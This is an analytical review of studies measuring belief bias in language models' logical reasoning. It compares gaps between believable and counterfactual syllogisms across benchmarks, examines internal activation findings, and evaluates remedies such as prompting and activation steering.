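Guessing would get about 48 of the 96 problems right, and so would judging by believability alone. Flan-PaLM 2's score of 68 is too high to be luck, but PaLM 2-M's 54 could easily be, so there is little sign that PaLM 2-M used logic on these problems. When the nouns were nonsense words, though, the PaLM models were fairly sensitive to validity. So PaLM 2-M could apparently follow an argument's form to some extent, but tended not to when it could answer from belief instead.

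Chinchilla is a less clear case. When judging arguments one at a time, it called most nonsense arguments valid, which suggests that it was not following their form. But when Lampinen and colleagues had it choose the valid conclusion from a list, it did far better than chance, and its answers depended less on whether the conclusions were believable.

### People and models on the same problems

Lampinen and colleagues found a gap in people too. They gave 985 people in the United Kingdom one syllogism each, along with two other kinds of problem. Like the models, people were more accurate when belief and logic agreed. The main mistake for both people and most of the models was accepting a believable conclusion whether or not it followed. The models also tended to get the same syllogisms wrong as people did, even after the researchers allowed for validity and believability.

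The Wason card task gave a different result. Everyone had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so guessing would be right 17% of the time. Most people did no better than that. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, got about 38% right when the rule was realistic and about 16% when it was arbitrary. Large models generally did better than people and made different errors. People often picked the two cards the rule mentions, while the models more often picked a card to which the rule did not apply. A similar gap in people and models is therefore weak evidence that they reach their answers in the same way.

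This comparison makes it hard to argue that a model with a gap does not reason, because by the same standard most people do not reason either. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning is a matter of degree in both. They also suggest that a model could have acquired the effect by copying human mistakes from its training text, or by learning to predict believable conclusions, which are usually right because most of what people write is believable. If the second explanation is correct, relying on content is a reasonable habit, and a noun-swap test is designed so that this habit leads to mistakes.

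Wu and colleagues reply that people and models may still differ in an important way. They borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what they do on a given occasion. They suggest that people have the competence to handle unfamiliar conditions but may need enough time to show it. In support, they cite research on how people imagine how events could have turned out differently.

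Wu and colleagues did not test people on their problems, with or without a time limit, so their study doesn't show how people would do on the 81 pairs or whether an extra ten minutes would close the gap.

Evidence from other problems is mixed. In Lampinen and colleagues' study, people who took longer on the card task were more accurate, but even the slow group did no better than chance on arbitrary rules. Offering an extra £0.50 for a correct answer did not clearly help. Lampinen and colleagues also cite a 2004 study by Inglis and Simpson in which mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved the arbitrary version less than half the time. On the syllogisms, slower people were no more accurate overall, although there was weak evidence that taking longer helped when belief and logic conflicted. These results are inconclusive because people chose how long to spend, and those who took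 longer may have been more careful or better at logic to begin with.

The gap could also reflect a failure of performance rather than competence. GPT-4 did better on the swapped logic problems when it wrote out its steps, so its direct answers had understated what it could do. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their test may not give models enough opportunity to work out the answers. They note that GPT-4 still had a substantial gap on addition problems after seeing up to 16 worked examples, and that the improvement was leveling off. However, they did not repeat the experiment with logic problems, so this evidence is only about addition.

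For many purposes, the comparison with people does not matter much. Wu and colleagues say that imitating human intelligence need not be the goal. If someone asks a model what follows from a surprising laboratory result, a gap of 22 points is a good reason to check the answer, even if a person would have made the same mistake.

### When there is no gap

Concluding from equal scores that a model reasons by form alone is just as risky, because the problems may be too easy. Lampinen and colleagues also used one-step problems such as "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are", where the model had to choose between "bigger than seas" and "smaller than seas". Neither the people nor any of the models were significantly less accurate on the absurd versions. But the models were less confident on those versions, as measured by the difference in probability between the two options. Content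 still affected the models, and it might have caused errors on harder problems.

A model can also close the gap by changing the nouns back and judging whether the restored conclusion is true. To detect this, the tester can start from default problems in which belief gives the wrong answer, such as the invalid argument about roses. When the tester swaps the nouns, a model that restores them instead of following the premises will recognize that roses are flowers and wrongly call the argument valid.

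Training on similar tests creates another problem. In many noun-swap problems, an absurd conclusion follows from absurd premises. A model that has seen enough of them could learn to answer "valid" whenever the conclusion is ridiculous. It would then score well on both versions with hardly any logic, because it would call ordinary arguments valid for being believable and strange ones valid for being strange. Invalid arguments with absurd conclusions would expose the habit:

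*All corgis are reptiles. All plants are reptiles. Therefore, all corgis are plants.*

A more capable model might instead learn to recognize a few common argument forms. This logical skill is real but narrow, and it may fail when the same argument is presented differently. The tester can reverse the order of the premises, or replace "all corgis are reptiles" with "nothing is a corgi unless it is a reptile". Neither change affects which conclusions follow. If the model's accuracy falls by the same amount on the default and swapped versions, there will still be no gap between them, but the drop shows that the model relies on familiar phrasing rather than on familiar facts.

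## How large the gap is in recent models

On short syllogisms, the best models tested in 2025 had almost no gap. Weaker models from that period often lost 20 points or more when a valid argument had an unbelievable conclusion. The published averages don't show this difference, and factors other than content also affect some of them. None of the studies below gives separate default and swapped scores for a model released in 2026, so they don't show how the strongest current models would do.

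### CounterLogic's average of 14 points

Joishy and colleagues built CounterLogic, a set of 1,800 yes-or-no problems, out of nested categories. They put sentences like "All cats are felines" and "Some cats are not felines" into nine argument forms, with 200 problems for each. Half of the problems are valid, and half agree with common knowledge. GPT-4o then rewrote them as ordinary prose so that models could not simply recognize a textbook formula. One of the problems, slightly shortened, is:

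*If all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes. Some aircraft are not planes. Are there any cars that are not vehicles?*

The answer is yes. The second sentence rules out "all aircraft are planes", so "all cars are vehicles" must also be false. Swapping "cars" and "vehicles" leaves the answer as yes but makes the conclusion true in the real world. A small DeepSeek model answered no to the original version and yes to the swapped one.

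The team tested 11 models on CounterLogic and five existing datasets, asking for step-by-step reasoning. On average, the models solved 72% of the valid problems whose content agreed with common knowledge and 58% of those whose content conflicted with it. The table breaks down this 14-point gap by dataset. Its averages are calculated from the paper's scores for each model, and its gaps are rounded after subtraction.

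| Dataset | Agrees with knowledge | Conflicts with knowledge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical syllogisms | 96 | 68 | 27 |
| LogicBench | 82 | 64 | 18 |
| FOLIO | 88 | 73 | 15 |
| KNOT, implicit | 32 | 19 | 13 |
| CounterLogic | 76 | 71 | 4 |
| KNOT, explicit | 59 | 55 | 4 |

LogicBench is a collection of logic questions in everyday language, and KNOT asks about passages that contradict known facts.

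Only CounterLogic and the hierarchical syllogisms came with labels for whether the content agreed with common knowledge. For the other datasets, the researchers asked each model whether the conclusion was factually correct and sorted the problems by its answers. This works badly for FOLIO. For instance, a model has no information about whether Joey is a wild turkey, so it will probably answer no, and the problem will count as conflicting although nothing in it contradicts common knowledge. So the FOLIO gap may come partly from comparing problems about well-known facts with problems about unfamiliar individuals. In KNOT, the sorting produced about 15 conflicting problems for every one that agreed.

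The average of 14 points is therefore a poor estimate of how a noun swap affects accuracy. CounterLogic's own problems are better controlled, though not perfect. The paper presents the inference from "all cats are dogs" to "some cats are dogs" as valid, but it is valid only in traditional logic. One of the ten chains of categories also treats all evergreens as trees, but some evergreens, such as ivy, are not trees.

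### Why the first version gave 27 points

The first version of the paper, then titled *If Pigs Could Fly… Can LLMs Logically Reason Through Counterfactuals?* (Balappanawar, Bonagiri and colleagues, 2025), reported a much larger drop in accuracy, averaging 27 points, from 96% to 69%. It described this as a result across six datasets.

Those numbers almost exactly match the results for the hierarchical syllogisms alone. The same is true for Qwen 2.5 72B. The first version reports a gap of 47 points for this model, while the later version reports 20 points overall and 47 on the hierarchical syllogisms. It seems that the first version presented the result for one dataset as the average for all six, and that the later version calculated the average correctly. Neither version explains the change. The first version's conclusion also mentions a drop of 35 points, which matches none of its other results.

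Both versions reported a small gap on CounterLogic itself, 3 points in the first and 4 in the second. The 27-point figure applies to hierarchical syllogisms.

### Scores by model

The table shows how the 11 models did on valid problems from the two datasets with proper labels. "Agree" and "conflict" mean agreeing or conflicting with common knowledge.

| Model | Syllogisms, agree | Syllogisms, conflict | Gap | CounterLogic, agree | CounterLogic, conflict | Gap |
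|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89.7 | 89.7 | 0.0 | 83.3 | 81.2 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation (70B) | 98.6 | 97.6 | 1.0 | 86.6 | 82.7 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2 | 91.7 | 7.5 | 55.3 | 52.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 97.4 | 76.1 | 21.3 | 64.8 | 58.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.4 | 76.0 | 21.4 | 74.7 | 65.2 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100.0 | 73.3 | 26.7 | 79.0 | 82.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.8 | 65.9 | 29.9 | 83.2 | 84.0 | −0.8 |
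| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.0 | 62.9 | 32.1 | 91.2 | 88.7 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 96.5 | 49.3 | 47.2 | 83.5 | 77.3 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.7 | 42.5 | 53.2 | 66.3 | 55.6 | 10.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.9 | 28.0 | 59.9 | 64.2 | 56.8 | 7.4 |

The two models at the top had almost no gap on the syllogisms, and they are the only ones in the study trained to reason at length before answering. The DeepSeek-R1 distillation is Llama 3.3 70B with further training on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The original Llama lost 30 points on syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, and the retrained one lost 1.

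The hierarchical syllogisms apparently included no invalid arguments, since each model's overall score equals the average of its two scores on valid ones. A model that answered yes to everything would therefore get 100% and show no gap. Always answering yes probably doesn't explain the results for o3-mini and the distillation, because their CounterLogic scores imply that they rejected about 92% of the invalid arguments in that set. Llama 3.1 8B's small gap is harder to trust, since it got barely half of CounterLogic's valid problems right.

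The two reasoning models still had gaps of about 15 points on FOLIO. The effect may still occur on longer problems even though it no longer occurs on short ones, or the gap may come from sorting the problems by the models' own answers. The published averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Joishy and colleagues also tested some of the models on syllogisms that used random strings as nouns, such as "nsjf" for "cat". Accuracy was highest with believable content, lower with random strings and lowest with unbelievable content. Step-by-step prompting raised the scores but didn't change this order. Compared with random strings, believable content seems to have helped these models and unbelievable content seems to have hurt them.

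### More steps, and negation

Joishy and colleagues tested whether longer arguments widen the gap by adding intermediate steps to the CounterLogic problems that contain an "if ... then" statement. For example, "if p then q" became "if p then x" and "if x then q". The gap was about 6 points with no added steps and hardly changed as the chains grew. They conclude that models fail because the problems conflict with their knowledge, not because they lose track of long deductions.

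The way the chains were built weakens this conclusion. Every added sentence was true in the real world, so a longer chain had more steps but no more false statements. A FOLIO problem with seven swapped premises differs because the model has to reason from an absurd premise at nearly every step.

The argument form made a much bigger difference. The gap was minimal for simple forms such as "if p then q; p; so q", but it was about 32 points for the disjunctive syllogism, which has the form "p or q; not p; so q". Here is an example with corgis:

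*Either all corgis are mammals or all mammals are corgis. Some corgis are not mammals. Therefore, all mammals are corgis.*

The gap also exceeded 30 points for the destructive dilemma. In this form, if p then q, if r then s, and at least one of q and s is false, so at least one of p and r is false. Both forms involve negation. Across all problems, models averaged 84% on forms without negation and 74% on forms with it.

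The paper describes the gap as universal across the nine forms, but this seems inconsistent with its own numbers. Two gaps of 30 points would alone raise the average over nine equally common forms by almost 7 points, and the average gap on CounterLogic was only 4. If these figures cover the same problems, the average gap on the other seven forms must have been slightly below zero. A tester who uses only "all A are B" arguments could therefore miss most of the effect.

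### Belief bias in 14 models

Poddar and colleagues tested newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, on their 160 syllogisms. The average belief bias was 10.8 points, and 12 of the 14 models did better when logic and belief agreed. The four most accurate models each had a bias below 2 points, while the largest bias of any model was 46.9 points.

These figures reflect both belief bias and a preference for one answer, because the study counts the conclusions of its 80 invented-word problems as unbelievable.

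It is possible to estimate how much of each model's bias that preference explains. Suppose a model gets a share *v* of the valid arguments and a share *i* of the invalid ones right, whatever they are about. With the study's group sizes, its apparent bias would be

(18*v* + 64*i*)/82 − (58*v* + 20*i*)/78 = 0.524 × (*i* − *v*)

The table compares this with the published bias. The last column is the answer-change rate between ordinary and invented words.

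| Model | Accuracy | Published bias | Expected from answer preference | Remainder | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 96.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8 | 7.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 7.9 |
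| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.9 | 12.5 | 2.4 | 10.1 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 79.4 | −7.9 | −9.5 | 1.6 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 72.7 | 28.0 | 29.8 | −1.8 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 8.5 | 19.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4 | −13.7 | −24.7 | 11.0 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3 | 12.9 | 13.6 | −0.7 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2 | 46.9 | 42.9 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.9 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 23.3 |

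Answer preference accounts for about 7 of the 10.8 points, leaving an average of about 4. It explains nearly all of the 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and all of the 28 for Qwen3-Next Thinking, which accepted only 42.8% of the valid arguments. In Gemma 3 27B, answer preference hides the belief bias. The model's published bias is negative, which suggests that it does better when belief and logic conflict, but it accepted 93.1% of the valid arguments and more than half of the invalid ones. Adjusting for that tendency to accept gives an ordinary belief bias of about 11 points.

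The remainders are rough and probably too low. A model biased against implausible conclusions will also reject more valid arguments, and this calculation counts some of those rejections as answer preference. Problems with invented words cannot show belief bias, so including them also lowers the measured effect. A better calculation would use only the 80 problems with real words, which should split into nearly even groups of 18, 20, 20 and 22.

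The paper also reports that the top models scored only about 52% on "natural language understanding" and infers that they struggle to judge plausibility. But the prompts asked only whether the conclusion followed, and the researchers got this score by regrading the same answers on whether the conclusion was believable. Logic and belief agree on 82 of the 160 problems, so a perfect logician would score 51%. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the models judge plausibility.

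Larger models were not always more accurate. GPT-OSS-20B, with 20 billion parameters, got 99.5% right, while Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, got 69.8%. The syllogisms were too easy for the best four models to show much of a gap.

### Duties, permissions and nonsense

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of content in arguments about what people must or may do: sensible ("It is not obligatory to eat breakfast"), contrary to common sense ("It is not obligatory to care for your children") and nonsense ("It is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet"). In 640 of the problems, the model must judge whether a single premise entails a conclusion, for example whether something that is not obligatory may be left undone. Another 480 are syllogisms, such as one in which all first-year students must submit assignments, Mia does not have to, and so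 Mia is not a first-year student.

The table gives the accuracy of five models that had to answer directly, without writing out their reasoning.

| Model | One premise: sensible | Contradictory | Nonsense | Syllogisms: sensible | Contradictory | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 72.3 | 87.3 | 83.1 | 78.8 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0 | 79.1 | 81.4 | 75.0 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| Phi-4 | 88.0 | 75.9 | 84.1 | 79.4 | 68.8 | 78.8 |
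| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.5 | 76.4 | 75.0 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.0 | 72.7 | 60.0 | 60.6 | 66.9 | 41.3 |

The paper lists Phi-4's first two scores the other way around and describes Phi-4 as an exception that did best on contradictory content. This looks like a mistake, because the other models' scores imply 200 sensible and 220 contradictory problems, and no whole number of correct answers out of 220 gives 88.0%. Swapping the two scores also gives the 82.5% total that the paper reports for Phi-4 elsewhere.

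With that correction, all five models scored 5 to 22 points lower on contradictory than on sensible content in the one-premise problems. GPT-4o had the largest gap even though it was the most accurate model overall. It scored 7 points lower with nonsense words than with sensible content, and another 15 points lower with contradictory content, so contradiction seems to have hurt it more than unfamiliarity did.

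The gap is not as consistent on the syllogisms, where it ranges from 11 points for Phi-4 to −6 for Llama 3.1 8B, which did better on the contradictory problems. Llama scored 41% with nonsense words, which is below chance, so disbelief was probably not its main difficulty with the syllogisms.

The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro fill the same templates with different content for each category instead of swapping matched nouns, so some of the sentences differ in more than their believability. They also combined valid and invalid arguments in each score, which can hide belief bias. Some labels are debatable. The researchers count "You can choose to take care of your health" as following from "You must take care of your health", but GPT-4o's output included the reasonable objection that "can choose" makes it sound optional.

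### The 2023 problems in later studies

The most direct way to update the 2023 scores would be to give newer models the same 81 pairs and report the scores for each version separately. Two later papers used these problems but combined the results for the two versions.

Balappanawar and colleagues included them in the first version of the CounterLogic paper, with one overall score for each model. OpenAI's o1-preview got 93.8%, the DeepSeek-R1 distillation 93.2%, GPT-4o 88.9% and Llama 3.1 8B 45.5%. The later version leaves this set out.

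An overall score still puts an upper limit on the gap. The error rate for o1-preview was 6.2%. If its score covers the default and swapped versions equally, the gap is at most about 12 points, because the model would have missed 12.4% of the swapped problems if every error came from them. If the score covers only the swapped versions, the gap is at most about 6 points. Either way, o1-preview's gap was smaller than the 16 points that GPT-4 had in 2023 with step-by-step prompting. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives a limit of 22 points, which is too high to show much about that model.

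In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-5.5, on ReDial, a benchmark that pairs questions in Standard American English with the same questions in African American Vernacular English. ReDial's logic section has 200 problems from LogicBench and 162 from FOLIO and the 2023 set. Judging by the count, these 162 are probably the default and swapped versions of all 81 pairs.

GPT-5.5 got 80.4% of the logic section right in Standard American English when it reasoned step by step, and 68.0% when it answered directly. The higher score means about 71 errors, which could include most of the 81 swapped problems or none of them, so the result puts no useful limit on the gap. Elle's study does give a sense of how much wording alone matters, since putting the problems into the other dialect without changing their content lowered GPT-5.5's score from 80.4% to 76.8%.

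### Which results can be compared

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B, GLM-4.6, o3-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 distillation all scored almost the same on believable and unbelievable syllogisms. GPT-5.5 has probably been tested on the swapped problems from 2023, but no score for them has been published. These studies give no separate scores for any newer model on long problems with several swapped premises, the kind on which GPT-4 lost 16 points.

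In the table below, rows are directly comparable only if they come from the same study and cover the same type of problem. The one partial exception is o1-preview, which can be compared with GPT-4 because both answered problems from the 2023 set.

| Study | Models | Problems | Gap in points | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joishy and colleagues | o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 distillation | Valid hierarchical syllogisms | 0 and 1 | Next row |
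| Joishy and colleagues | Nine other models | Valid hierarchical syllogisms | 33 on average (7 to 60) | Row above |
| Joishy and colleagues | o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 distillation | Valid CounterLogic problems | 2 and 4 | Next row |
| Joishy and colleagues | Nine other models | Valid CounterLogic problems | 5 on average (−4 to 11) | Row above |
| Joishy and colleagues | All 11 models | FOLIO, sorted by each model's own beliefs | 15 on average | No other row |
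| Poddar and colleagues | Four most accurate models | Syllogisms, half with invented words | 1 to 2 | Next row, with caution |
| Poddar and colleagues | Ten other models | Syllogisms, half with invented words | −14 to 47, partly from answer preference | Row above, with caution |
| Ozeki and colleagues | Five models, answering directly | One-premise arguments about duties | 5 to 22 | No other row |
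| Ozeki and colleagues | Five models, answering directly | Syllogisms about duties | −6 to 11 | No other row |
| Balappanawar and colleagues | o1-preview | The 2023 problems | At most about 12 | GPT-4 in 2023, roughly |
| Elle | GPT-5.5 | The 2023 problems combined with LogicBench | Not reported | No other row |

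## What happens inside the models and what reduces the gap

Accuracy scores show that believable content changes a model's answers, but not how. Researchers looking for the cause inside open models with up to 32 billion parameters have found that the internal states behind "valid" and "true" overlap. They have also found several ways to shrink the gap on syllogisms. Some make better use of the model's own reasoning, while others pass the logic to a separate classifier or program. There is little evidence that any of them closes the gap on longer problems like those in FOLIO.

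### "Valid" and "true" inside a model

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called its activations, which the next layer uses as input. Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token before the answer in ten models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models judged whether 1,280 syllogisms were valid and, as a separate task, whether 1,056 single statements such as "All evergreens are pines" were true.

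For each layer, the team calculated a validity vector:

validity vector = average activations when the model answers "valid" − average activations when it answers "invalid"

They calculated a plausibility vector in the same way from the answers "true" and "false". Each vector is a direction in the model's activation space. If the validity vector captures what the model uses to decide, adding it should turn "invalid" answers into "valid" ones, and subtracting it should do the opposite. This changed nearly every answer when done in late layers and almost none in early layers.

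The two vectors point in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, on which 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, was between 0.48 and 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two models the paper examines most closely. That is an angle of roughly 50 to 60 degrees. As a control, the team compared the validity vector with vectors for two other distinctions, harmful versus harmless requests and broader versus narrower categories. Those similarities were all between −0.17 and 0.13.

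The overlap also affects the models' answers. When the team added or subtracted the plausibility vector while a model was judging an argument, the model often reversed its verdict on validity. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where this changed more than three-quarters of the verdicts, and in the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it changed about half. Adding the vector can therefore make a model call an invalid argument valid, much as a believable conclusion does.

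Models with more overlap tended to have more belief bias. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in similarity was associated with about 5.6 more points of bias, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 10 points. Overlap cannot fully explain the bias, because step-by-step prompting greatly reduced it without clearly changing the similarity.

The vectors may also overlap partly because "valid" and "true" are similar words. They come from the last token before the answer, where late-layer activations largely determine the next word. The controls don't rule out this explanation, since "harmless" is not close in meaning to "valid". Having the models answer both questions with arbitrary letters would be a better check.

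Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the overlap comes from the training text, where most valid arguments probably also have true premises. A model trained on few valid arguments with false conclusions may not learn to distinguish validity from truth.

### A circuit for "all A are B"

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that carry out a syllogism. They worked mainly with GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million parameters. They gave it the prompt "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared its scores for C, the right answer, and B, the wrong one.

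They then broke the link between the premises by changing the second B to an unused letter. While the model processed this broken version, they replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from the intact version. If the preference for C came back, that component probably helped to produce it. Most of the components they tested were attention heads, which move information from one token to another. They describe a process with four stages:

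1. Early heads favor B, because the text has already continued "all A are" with B once.
2. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises.
3. One head in a middle layer lowers the score of B.
4. Later heads carry C to the end of the text, where it becomes the most likely next word.

Disabling these heads made the model worse at the task, and disabling all the other heads left its performance intact. Both results held when numbers replaced the letters or "each ... is" replaced "all ... are", so in this sense the circuit is independent of content.

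With real nouns, the circuit was enough by itself when the premises were true, such as "all men are humans", but not when they were false, such as "all people are blond". Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that beliefs in other heads contaminate the circuit. However, disabling those heads made the model perform worse on false premises than it originally had, so some of them may have been helping.

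Another of their experiments gives better evidence that content affects the models' reasoning. In "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are", the word "pilots" should not affect the choice between "blond" and "people". When the terms were letters, changing the first one made no difference on average. When they were real nouns, changing it roughly halved the odds in favor of the right word, although the effect varied a lot between problems. Kim and colleagues infer that additional attention heads bring in knowledge about particular words.

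The circuit may involve less logic than its name suggests. All the arguments were valid and the model only had to choose between two words, so a rule such as "avoid the word that appears twice" would always have been right. The same rule would probably also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, a conclusion that does not follow from the premises. GPT-2 Medium was also poor at syllogisms in general. Of 15 valid forms, it reached 60% accuracy on only four, and its accuracy on the hardest was 4%.

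### What small models cannot settle

Kim and colleagues found similar patterns in several other models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. Even within that range, larger versions of GPT-2 spread the work over more attention heads in a more complicated way, and Qwen 2.5 suppressed the wrong word at a different point in the sentence. We therefore cannot assume that a model hundreds of times larger has the same circuit.

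The vector study covers larger models, but Bertolazzi and colleagues examined activations only just before the answer. A model that first writes thousands of tokens of reasoning has already done much of the deduction by then. The researchers acknowledge this limit, which applies most of all to reasoning models, the ones with the smallest gaps on short syllogisms. The internal evidence so far is therefore better at explaining why models have the bias than why some lack it.

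### Asking first whether the conclusion is true

The simplest remedy is Flag and Reason, proposed by Joishy and colleagues. The tester first asks the model whether the conclusion is factually correct, allowing only a yes or no answer, and then gives it the logic problem in the same conversation. Answering the factual question first is meant to help the model set that knowledge aside. Putting both questions into a single prompt gave no improvement.

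Joishy and colleagues report that this cut the average gap for 11 models from 14 points to 7 and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. These averages cover six datasets, and the benefit was very uneven. The table gives the average gap on valid problems, calculated from the individual models' scores.

| Dataset | Gap without the extra question | Gap with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical syllogisms | 27.3 | 10.9 |
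| LogicBench | 17.9 | 0.7 |
| FOLIO | 15.4 | 15.5 |
| KNOT, implicit | 13.2 | 11.9 |
| CounterLogic | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| KNOT, explicit | 4.2 | 4.8 |

Nearly all of the reduction came from two datasets, and the reduction on LogicBench is partly due to gaps in opposite directions cancelling out. Llama 3.1 8B went from 5 points better on believable conclusions to 45 points worse. Without that model, the LogicBench gap would have fallen from about 19 points to 5. On FOLIO, the extra question made no difference.

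It also seems to make models more likely to answer yes. Because half of the CounterLogic problems are valid, the published scores imply that accuracy rose from about 74% to 79% on valid arguments but fell from about 92% to 88% on invalid ones, for a net gain of only one point. GPT-4o went from 87% to nearly 100% on the hierarchical syllogisms, but since these apparently include no invalid arguments, the gain may reflect better logic, a greater tendency to answer yes, or both.

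The method costs one short exchange per problem and needs no access to the model's internals. The model still does all the reasoning itself.

### Writing out the steps

Step-by-step prompting helped most of the models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested. The table shows six of the ten models. It uses the version of belief bias that weights the four combinations of validity and believability equally.

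| Model | Bias, direct | Bias, step by step | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8 | 14.7 | 75.7 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.8 | 9.5 | 81.6 | 94.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21.3 | 10.4 | 81.0 | 89.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12.9 | −0.6 | 86.7 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.3 | 1.7 | 86.5 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.3 | 6.4 | 90.9 | 95.6 |

These are improvements in the models' own reasoning, since nothing else contributed to the answers. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 29% of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions when it answered directly and 71% when it wrote out its steps. But with two other wordings of the step-by-step prompt, the same model mostly answered without writing any steps, so the team had to leave those results out of its regression.

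The bias can also appear in the written steps. Joishy and colleagues found the 14-point gap in models that were already reasoning step by step. Some of the models' explanations followed the pattern "Although the premises state X, we know Y", which brings in knowledge that the prompt had told the model to ignore. The team also estimated which sentences in the written reasoning most influenced later ones. In ordinary step-by-step answers, sentences that recalled facts were among the most influential. After the extra question about the conclusion, sentences that drew inferences became more influential.

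On the 81 FOLIO pairs from 2023, having GPT-4 write out its steps narrowed its gap by only about 4 points. The main drawback is that the model has to generate far more text.

### Changing the activations

If a direction in the activations carries the bias, one remedy is to push against it while the model is running. This is called activation steering:

new activations = old activations + *α* × steering vector

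Here *α* sets the strength and direction of the push. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same.

Bertolazzi and colleagues made their steering vector by subtracting the average activations during the true-or-false task from the average during the validity task. Steering with it reduced Qwen2.5-32B's belief bias from 34.8 points to 7.2, but raised its accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.2%. Those figures imply that accuracy rose from 64% to about 79% on incongruent problems and fell from 99% to about 86% on congruent ones, so the model relied less on believability without getting much better at logic. For Qwen3-14B, the paper reports that accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%, but 96.7% is also one of the paper's step-by-step scores for that model, so it may be a copying error.

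Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, built their steering vector from the difference between activations that led to right answers and those that led to wrong ones. They tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 2,400 syllogisms. At the best steering strength for each model, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy rose from 58% to 74% and its content effect fell from 44 points to 6, while Gemma 2 9B lost about two points of accuracy and its content effect fell from 8.5 points to 1.9. For Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, no strength improved the balance of accuracy and content effect.

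The reason for those two failures casts some doubt on the successes. A negative *α* generally made the models better on valid arguments and a positive one on invalid arguments, so the vector partly works by shifting the models toward one answer. As in the SemEval metric, half of the content effect in this study measures a preference for one answer over the other. Steering a model until it says "valid" and "invalid" about equally often would lower that half even if beliefs affected its answers as much as before.

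Valentino and colleagues then made the direction of the push depend on the argument. Their method, K-CAST, stores the activations for a set of training arguments whose validity is known. For a new argument, it finds the most similar stored activations and pushes the model toward "valid" if most of them came from valid arguments, and toward "invalid" otherwise. This raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 78% to 93% but left Qwen 2.5 3B's at 85%.

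In K-CAST, the vote nearly decides the answer. The method shows that Llama's activations contained more information about validity than the model used in its answers. But a classifier trained on correct labels extracts that information, so the higher score does not mean the model has learned to reason from absurd premises.

The steering vectors did not reliably help with other problems. Valentino and colleagues tried them on ProntoQA, whose questions require deductions from several premises and so are closer to FOLIO's. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 53.6% to 56.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% for Gemma 2 9B. Steering also made all three models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and Gemma was again the most affected.

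### Translating words into letters inside the model

Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, try to put the model into the state it would be in if the nouns were letters. They paired each of 2,780 English syllogisms with a version about A, B and C and recorded the model's activations on both. For each of several middle layers, they trained a small network, called an Abstractor, to predict suitable activations for a lettered version from the activations for the worded one. The model processes each new syllogism twice. The Abstractors make their predictions from the first pass, and the method blends those predictions into the model's activations during the second.

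The table compares this with two other remedies on three models. Fine-tuning here means further training on syllogisms with known answers. Each score is accuracy multiplied by (1 − belief bias), with the bias as a proportion, so a model with 90% accuracy and a 20-point bias would score 72.

| Model | No remedy | Step by step | Fine-tuning | Abstractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.8 | 81.7 | 98.6 | 95.4 |
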